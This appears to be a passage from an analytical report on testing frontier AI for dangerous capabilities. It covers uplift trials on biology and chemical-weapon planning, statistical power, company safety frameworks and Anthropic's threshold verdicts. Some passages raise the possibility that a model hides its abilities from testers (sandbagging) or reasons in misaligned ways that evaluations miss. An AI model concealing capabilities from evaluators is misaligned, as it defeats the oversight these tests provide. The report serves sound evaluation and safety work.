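METR had raised a related concern about Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing significant misaligned "instinctual" reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. It considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable.

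## What trials with human participants add

Even a test that draws out everything a model can do doesn't show how much the model helps someone else. A novice may be unable to use the model's advice, or may easily find the same advice online, so a score can overstate the help. A score can also understate it, because a person can correct the model's mistakes and get it past a step where it would fail alone.

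*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by a team mostly from Amazon. In it, 527 people with limited technical training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model and others only a search engine. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but the model improved the plans enough to meet the study's standard for uplift only in the radiological domain.

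A randomised uplift trial directly measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, randomly assign them to work with the model or with only ordinary tools, and give both groups the same task. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in skill and motivation. Before seeing any data, the researchers also choose an endpoint, the result that will decide the question, so that they can't later pick a measure that supports the answer they want. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the model alone, to see whether people add anything or merely pass on its answers.

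### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had the internet with AI tools blocked.

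The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

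Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference with models, percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
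| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that probability fell to 2.5%. Whether the result for this task is significant therefore depends on whether the analysis includes the dropouts. Including them is safer, because the people who stayed were not a random selection.

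After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of at least some improvement was 85.5%. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its priors are right.) People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. These 21 results are not independent evidence of uplift, because anyone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the next.

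The effect is much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without access did about equally well.

Part of the gap may come from how the laboratory novices used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and more practice at prompting might not have fixed those errors.

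### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The interval for the primary endpoint runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9, so the result is compatible with the models making novices less successful or more than doubling their completion rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, which left few successes to compare. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

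n ≈ [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive, z₁ is 1.64, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With 76 people per group and a base rate of 6.6%, the formula gives a p₂ of about 20%. The trial's exact test is stricter, which raises the figure to about 22%. So the trial could reliably detect only an increase to more than three times the base rate. Hong and colleagues' slightly more favourable calculation gave it 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

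The result is still evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with models. If models doubled the success rate, we would expect about six of the nine to have used them.

| Effect of models on the completion rate | Chance that exactly four of the nine had models | Likelihood ratio, compared with no effect | Probability of this effect, starting from even odds against no effect |
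|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1 | |
| Doubled | 10% | 0.41 | 29% |
| Tripled | 3.8% | 0.15 | 13% |

Someone who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of 29%. That is a real change, but eight weeks of laboratory work provided only about 1.3 bits of evidence.

### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, and a small or noisy trial will usually provide too little evidence to reject that assumption. Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the model makes a difference large enough to matter, much as tests for the absence of a capability start by assuming that the capability is present. Researchers first set a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and rule out an uplift that large only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. The standard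 version also tests for an equally large decrease in performance, but only an increase matters when the concern is danger.

The upper limit of the interval for the core tasks was 6.9 points, so the trial would have shown that there was no meaningful uplift on its endpoint if the margin were 10 points, but not if it were five. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. The trial's upper limit for the ratio was 2.62, which rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on how much uplift is tolerable. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect an increase, not to rule one out, so applying a margin now is only an illustration.

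Ruling out a smaller increase takes a larger trial. If the models truly made no difference and the base rate was 6.6%, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval fell below five points. For a margin of two points, they would need about 2,400 per group. Researchers can't derive the right margin from statistics. A rise of five points means 50 extra successes per 1,000 people who try, and whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success could do.

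### Which error to guard against

The dispute over significance thresholds began with OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, gave half of each group access to GPT-4, and asked everyone to research five stages of making a biological threat. The experts with access used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. No difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy would have given a significant result.

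Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question. His objection has merit because the correction would make real effects much harder to detect. Five measures on five tasks for two groups make 50 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would cut the permitted false positive rate for each from 5% to 0.1%. A comparison that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would then have about a 27% chance.

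Marcus also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored high on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. This is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 17% of the time. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

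An uplift trial tests whether the model helps participants, so the Bonferroni correction makes it harder to conclude that the model is dangerous, rather than harder to conclude that it is safe, as in tests for the absence of a capability.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to reverse the usual priorities, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They propose at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, while keeping the usual 5% limit on false positives. They also want researchers to correct leniently for multiple comparisons and publish the uncorrected results too. Current practice is far from this. Four of the nine earlier evaluations they list did not disclose the number of participants.

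*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false positives for new claims about AI's effects, because researchers in a young field can analyse their data in many ways and early errors can set bad precedents. The paper covers trials of every kind of AI use, including ones where overstating the benefits could lead to hasty deployment. For misuse trials, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument, because a false positive there usually leads to extra safeguards or another test.

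The two proposals conflict mainly when a trial is small. The table shows how many people each group would need for a one-sided test to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

| Limit on false positives | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 per group | 470 per group |
| 0.5% | 510 per group | 760 per group |

A trial with 760 people per group would satisfy both, but with only 76, researchers have to choose which error to risk. Both proposals also recommend equivalence testing to show that an effect is absent or small.

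Gupta and colleagues used a rule that guards strongly against false alarms. The model must produce a gain that is significant after a Bonferroni correction and covers at least 10% of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an existing plan. If each comparison had 80% power and the two were independent, a real effect would pass both only 64% of the time. Radiological uplift passed anyway, which makes that result more convincing, but the strict rule also makes the negative results in the other three domains less reassuring.

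*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most such studies will be too small to have much statistical power. It suggests having every participant attempt every segment of a procedure, so that researchers can see where the model helps. This design is useful for finding out how uplift happens, but it can't establish an upper limit on its size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks developers to at least make clear what their trial had the power to show.

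### Slow trials and stand-in attackers

Larger trials are expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, and one with 470 people per group would need about 147,000. OpenAI deliberately kept its study small for a different reason. Every participant learns something about making biological threats, and repeating the study for each new model would expose more people to that information.

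Developers also release new models faster than researchers can publish trial results. Participants in the laboratory trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and stronger models have followed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to avoid running a new trial for every release. They would predict uplift from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials, and run a new trial when the prediction is worrying. But few trials are available so far to fit the regression, and the contrast between the computer-based and laboratory results suggests that higher benchmark scores may add little practical help.

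It is also becoming harder to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can use public models after hours. Either would make the measured uplift too small. In the laboratory trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The participants may also differ from the people who would cause harm. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up, but they barred participants from studying outside the sessions and ended the work after eight weeks. Gupta and colleagues gave participants an attacker's profile to imitate, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only guess whether the plans would work.

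An average over novices can also hide large gains for a few skilled people. In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more than the students, though the experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. Walsh describes a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that found no significant benefit from chatbots in planning biological attacks. Partway through, RAND added a team with extensive experience of language models, and that team's average score was almost double that of the comparable teams.

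## What frontier safety frameworks can conclude from threshold tests

A developer usually has to decide about a model before the evidence is complete. It may have benchmark scores, reports from expert red-teamers and an uplift trial of an older model, but no careful trial of the model it is about to release. Companies write frontier safety frameworks to settle in advance how they will use results like these to decide on safeguards or release.

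### How three companies reach a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could create new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI can then order a deeper study, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation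 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds below them. The company sets each alert threshold low enough that a model below it should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Such a result tells readers more than a yes or no, because it places the model below the alert threshold, between the alert threshold and the critical level, or above the critical level.

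Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has four thresholds. The first two concern biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. The third concerns misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and the fourth concerns the automation of research.

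Under Anthropic's policy, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs test results together with safeguards and other evidence. The policy sets no fixed early-warning scores. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks.

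Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks by malicious users, although the company tests its models' hacking skills. The network test used as an example throughout this report would therefore be directly relevant to a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. A framework can support conclusions only about the dangers it lists. All three companies also make the final decision themselves.

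### How early an early warning has to be

An alert has to allow for progress before the next test, for the time it takes to install safeguards, for better elicitation after release and for measurement error. If developers measure capability on a scale where progress multiplies, such as METR's time horizon, they can calculate the alert level as:

alert level = threshold / (G × E × M), where G = 2^((T + L) / D)

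T is the time between tests, L is the time needed to prepare safeguards, and D is the time capability takes to double. E is the factor by which better elicitation might raise the score, and M is an allowance for measurement error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and that horizons double every four months. The developer tests every three months and needs three months to prepare, so G is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If E is 2 and M is 1.5, the three factors multiply to about 8.5, and the alert level should be 40/8.5, or about 4.7 hours. If horizons grow steadily and the measurements are accurate, the alert would come about a year before the developer's models crossed the danger threshold. A positive result at the alert level is therefore a good reason to start preparing, but only weak evidence that the model is dangerous now.

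If progress becomes twice as fast, G is squared, rising from 2.8 to 8, and the developer has to lower its alert level to 1.7 hours. If it keeps the old level, it will have much less time than it planned, and it may notice the change in pace only after several tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin of this kind, a sixfold safety buffer, and called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. If the buffer was also measured in effective compute, it covered the interval between tests and left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought evaluation science was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. But uncertainty about the right size is a reason for a larger margin, and outsiders can't check whether a developer's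 margin is adequate if the developer doesn't state one.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to define levels of risk, including levels based on capability, and to decide beforehand which they will accept. They must add a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

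The code also asks for state-of-the-art evaluations. Signatories must try to elicit as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. With some exceptions, they must bring in qualified outside evaluators. These requirements cover most of the ways a negative result can mislead. But the code sets no minimum number of trials, detection rate or statistical power, so two signatories could both comply while running tests of very different strength.

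California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. A large developer of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and assesses whether its models have reached them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so it can comply using tests that would miss many dangerous models, as long as it describes its procedure honestly and follows it.

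Anthropic handles these legal duties in separate documents, partly because laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk more specifically than its own policy. A statement that a model has not reached a threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore does not establish whether it has reached a legal threshold.

### Anthropic's move away from preset levels

The 2023 policy followed the if-then model that Karnofsky defends. Anthropic called each required set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. In stages, Anthropic made its verdicts depend less directly on test results. In October 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations chosen in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

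Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. By 2024, Anthropic believed that the levels of this ability it had originally considered did not call for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to further testing. In March 2025, it also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before reaching the level below it.

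Version 3, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not determine with existing evaluation science whether they had crossed it. In biology, models succeeded on most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous and stronger models were available before it ended.

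Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cited two other reasons for the change: a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company might be unable to build alone. It also worried that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Better tests would have solved only the problem of ambiguity. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations on its own.

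Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the documents companies publish with new models, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under version 3. *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests, notes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but this depended on judgement because the model had reached the top of many of the tests.

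### The biological verdicts of 2026

Through the second half of 2026, Anthropic judged that its main models had reached the CB-1 biological threshold but not CB-2, though its confidence varied. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2.

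These verdicts depend partly on how the thresholds are worded. Under Anthropic's March 2025 definition, a model would reach a higher threshold if it substantially raised what a moderately resourced state programme could develop. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to meeting that definition. In May 2026, two weeks before METR published its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the definition to fit the threat better. A model now has to replace rare specialists, which is a different and probably harder standard.

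Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "treated as CB-1" and released it with the same biological protections as Opus 5. A developer can apply safeguards without proving that a model needs them, so this label is also different from a positive result. It mostly shows that the developer could not, or did not try to, rule the capability out.

The November tests included two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for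 feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed the verdict, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. The results support both the verdict and his doubt about advance warning. The estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so the chance that this model had crossed CB-2 was probably small. But if poor judgement is the only thing limiting the models, an improvement in judgement could make all their other skills usable at once, and a slow rise in the other scores would give little warning of that.

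MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 decision rested mostly on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in red-teaming exercises with experts and non-experts. These exercises test the bottleneck more directly than a quiz does, but they are slow and hard to repeat with many different set-ups.

### A research threshold met by expectation

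Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it had seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

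Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. This takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would at first have to speed up researchers' work about four to nine times to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, so a developer at double its old pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

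Tests of individual models mostly address the first route. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one with those tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. METR (2026) reached a similar but uncertain conclusion about Mythos 5.2 after testing it and getting some information from Anthropic.

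The second route depends on the pace of progress across many models. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from numbers in the private version. METR's reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

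METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

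These figures show that a verdict can mean little near a threshold. Treating the main interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Either "reached" or "not reached" would have been defensible, but readers given only the verdict could not have known how close the other was. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

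On November 9, Anthropic published its judgement that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day, it declared in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is going. Mowshowitz thought the assessment of Mythos 5.2 should also have triggered the threshold.

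It makes sense to take expected acceleration into account, because benchmark scores describe research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check forecasts that are withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

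It is also unclear what the declaration requires. The policy requires outside review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the pace of progress but did not name a model that had crossed it. The company was still evaluating the implications when it filed.

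### How strong the evidence has to be

None of these frameworks specifies how strong a negative result must be to justify a release. Kaur's decision rule can supply a minimum. If missing a dangerous model is K times as bad as delaying a safe one, the expected costs of releasing and delaying are equal when the odds of danger are 1 to K, so the developer should release the model only below those odds. To get there from the prior odds, the evidence must bring the likelihood ratio down to:

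required likelihood ratio = 1 / (K × prior odds)

With even prior odds and a K of 100, the required ratio is 0.01, or 6.6 bits of evidence. The example test from the first section, which misses 20% of dangerous models, provides only 2.2 bits. The next table shows how many prompts without misbehavior would be enough if each prompt were an independent trial and an acceptable model misbehaved half as often as an unacceptable one.

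| Probability of danger before testing | K | Required likelihood ratio | Bits | Clean prompts, rate of 1% | Clean prompts, rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 1,372 | 138,145 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.19 | 2.4 | 330 | 33,213 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.019 | 5.7 | 787 | 79,261 |

A tenfold change in K, which measures how serious a mistake would be, affects the required test size much less than a hundredfold change in how rare the behaviour is. People who disagree strongly about how serious a mistake would be may therefore still agree on roughly how large a test should be, provided they agree on what rate of misbehaviour would be unacceptable.

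The decision to release can depend more on the prior than on the test result. At a prior of 1% and a K of 100, the required ratio is 0.99, so almost any negative result would justify release. If a developer bases such a low prior on the new model's similarity to a safe predecessor, its argument is weaker when progress speeds up.

K also depends on what the developer would do if it thought the model was dangerous. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards and ten times as bad as unnecessarily withholding the model. The developer should then add safeguards if the odds of danger are above 1 to 1,000, and withhold the model if they are above 1 to 10. If the probability of danger is 2%, the odds are 1 to 49, so the developer should release the model with safeguards, provided the safeguards work. This helps explain why Anthropic could reasonably add biological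 protections to models that had not clearly crossed a threshold. Because K differs between decisions, a single verdict can't set the right response for all of them.

### Why negatives from one set-up do not add up

A developer might hope to reach 6.6 bits by combining several weaker tests. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Two independent negatives would give 1/81, just short of the required 1/100, and three would give 1/729.

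But the campaigns may share a fault. All of them might use the same scaffold, the same computing budget or the same copy of the model, which still refuses some requests. Let w be the probability that the shared set-up fails to draw out a dangerous model's capability, so that the model looks exactly like a safe one in every campaign. If L is the combined likelihood ratio when the set-up works, the true ratio is:

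likelihood ratio = w + (1 − w) × L

| Negative campaigns | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault | 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 10 | below one in a billion | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The ratio cannot fall below w, the chance of a shared fault, however many campaigns the developer runs. If the required ratio is 0.01, the developer has to show that this chance is less than 1%, and more negative results from the same set-up can't show that. The same limit applies to prompts. With a 10% chance of a shared fault, 915 clean prompts reduce the odds of danger by a factor of about nine, instead of the 100 they would give if a shared fault were impossible.

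Using different set-ups helps much more than repeating campaigns in the same one. If three campaigns use three set-ups, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, their combined ratio is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. That meets the requirement, which no number of campaigns in just one of those set-ups could do. In practice the failures would not be fully independent, because testers copy each other's methods and a model that hides its ability might do so in every set-up.

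Teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercises reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools rather than to the model's ability. If those problems lowered the feasibility scores, they could have done so for every team that used the same tools. Adding more teams with the same tools would not have shown how well the model performs with better tools.

Developers should count separate sources of evidence rather than tests. A benchmark, a red-teaming exercise and an outside evaluation add less than they appear to if all three use the developer's standard interface. Testing a fine-tuned copy of the model, or having an outside team test the model with its own scaffold, would add more, because these tests are less likely to miss a capability for the same reason.

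### Whether to fix the threshold beforehand

The main argument for preset thresholds is that they limit a developer's ability to explain away a result it dislikes. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to analyse a test, and each wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of safe ones. If the developer picks one beforehand, a negative result provides about 2.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If it tries all five and publishes any that clears the model, it will clear about 67% of dangerous models and nearly all safe ones, assuming the five err independently. A published negative then provides only about 0.6 bits. The errors of real analyses would overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but readers can't tell how much smaller.

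Preset thresholds also let outsiders check a company's claims. METR could challenge Anthropic's August statement because the policy set a numerical threshold. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "significant" acceleration, the difference between 1.97 and "less than two" would not have mattered, and nobody could have identified the day the company should have acted.

But a numerical threshold binds a developer only if its definition and measurement method stay fixed. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a developer could have used them to argue either that the threshold was met or that it wasn't. Anthropic also revised the research threshold on July 8, a week before the cutoff date for the models covered in its August report. The revision clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep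 overall progress constant. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This is a sensible argument about runaway self-improvement, but the company had to settle the question just as its models were approaching the threshold.

The case for overall judgement is that it lets decision-makers use everything they know. A fixed test can become too easy, appear in the training data or miss a new route to harm. A fixed threshold can also prove needlessly strict, as Anthropic's threshold for self-copying did. When METR's tasks could no longer set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, evaluators relying on the test alone could not have reached a conclusion, but METR could still use the trend and Anthropic's information.

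In his review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. Even good judgement provides little evidence to outsiders who lack the information behind it and know that the company profits from releasing the model.

Developers can get much of the benefit of both a preset rule and staff judgement by making the rule binding in only one direction. A score above the alert level would always lead to safeguards and a published explanation. Staff could add precautions when a score was below that level, but could not cancel those the rule required. They could still replace a bad test if they published the change and the old test's result for the current model. This approach would cause more false alarms than relying on judgement alone. Those are acceptable when the response is a filter or extra monitoring,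 but much more disruptive when the response is to stop training.

The table below sets out what a threshold test can establish under any of these frameworks.

| Conclusion | Does a threshold test support it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the tested task | Yes, after a positive result | Testers have ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers |
| The model's success rate is below a stated bound on tasks like these, in this set-up | Yes, after enough failures | The bound allows for trials that resemble one another |
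| The developer's own alert condition has been met | Yes | The developer fixed the test and cut-off beforehand |
| The model lacks the dangerous capability | Only with stated assumptions | The procedure finds the capability in comparable models, and the model is not hiding it |
| Attackers could not get the capability out of the model | Only with stated assumptions | Testers had at least the attackers' skill, tools and access, and the weights stay secure |
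| The model will stay below the threshold until the next test | Only with stated assumptions | Progress and new elicitation methods stay within the margin |
| The model is safe enough to release | Only with stated assumptions | The prior, the cost of each error and the effect of safeguards are explicit, and harm requires the tested capability |
| A capable model will help real people cause harm | Only with stated assumptions | The task resembles the real act, and users can apply the model's help |
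| The model is a certain distance from the threshold | No, from the verdict alone | Readers need the score and its uncertainty |
| The model is not concealing its ability | No, from its answers alone | Testers need evidence that the model does not control |
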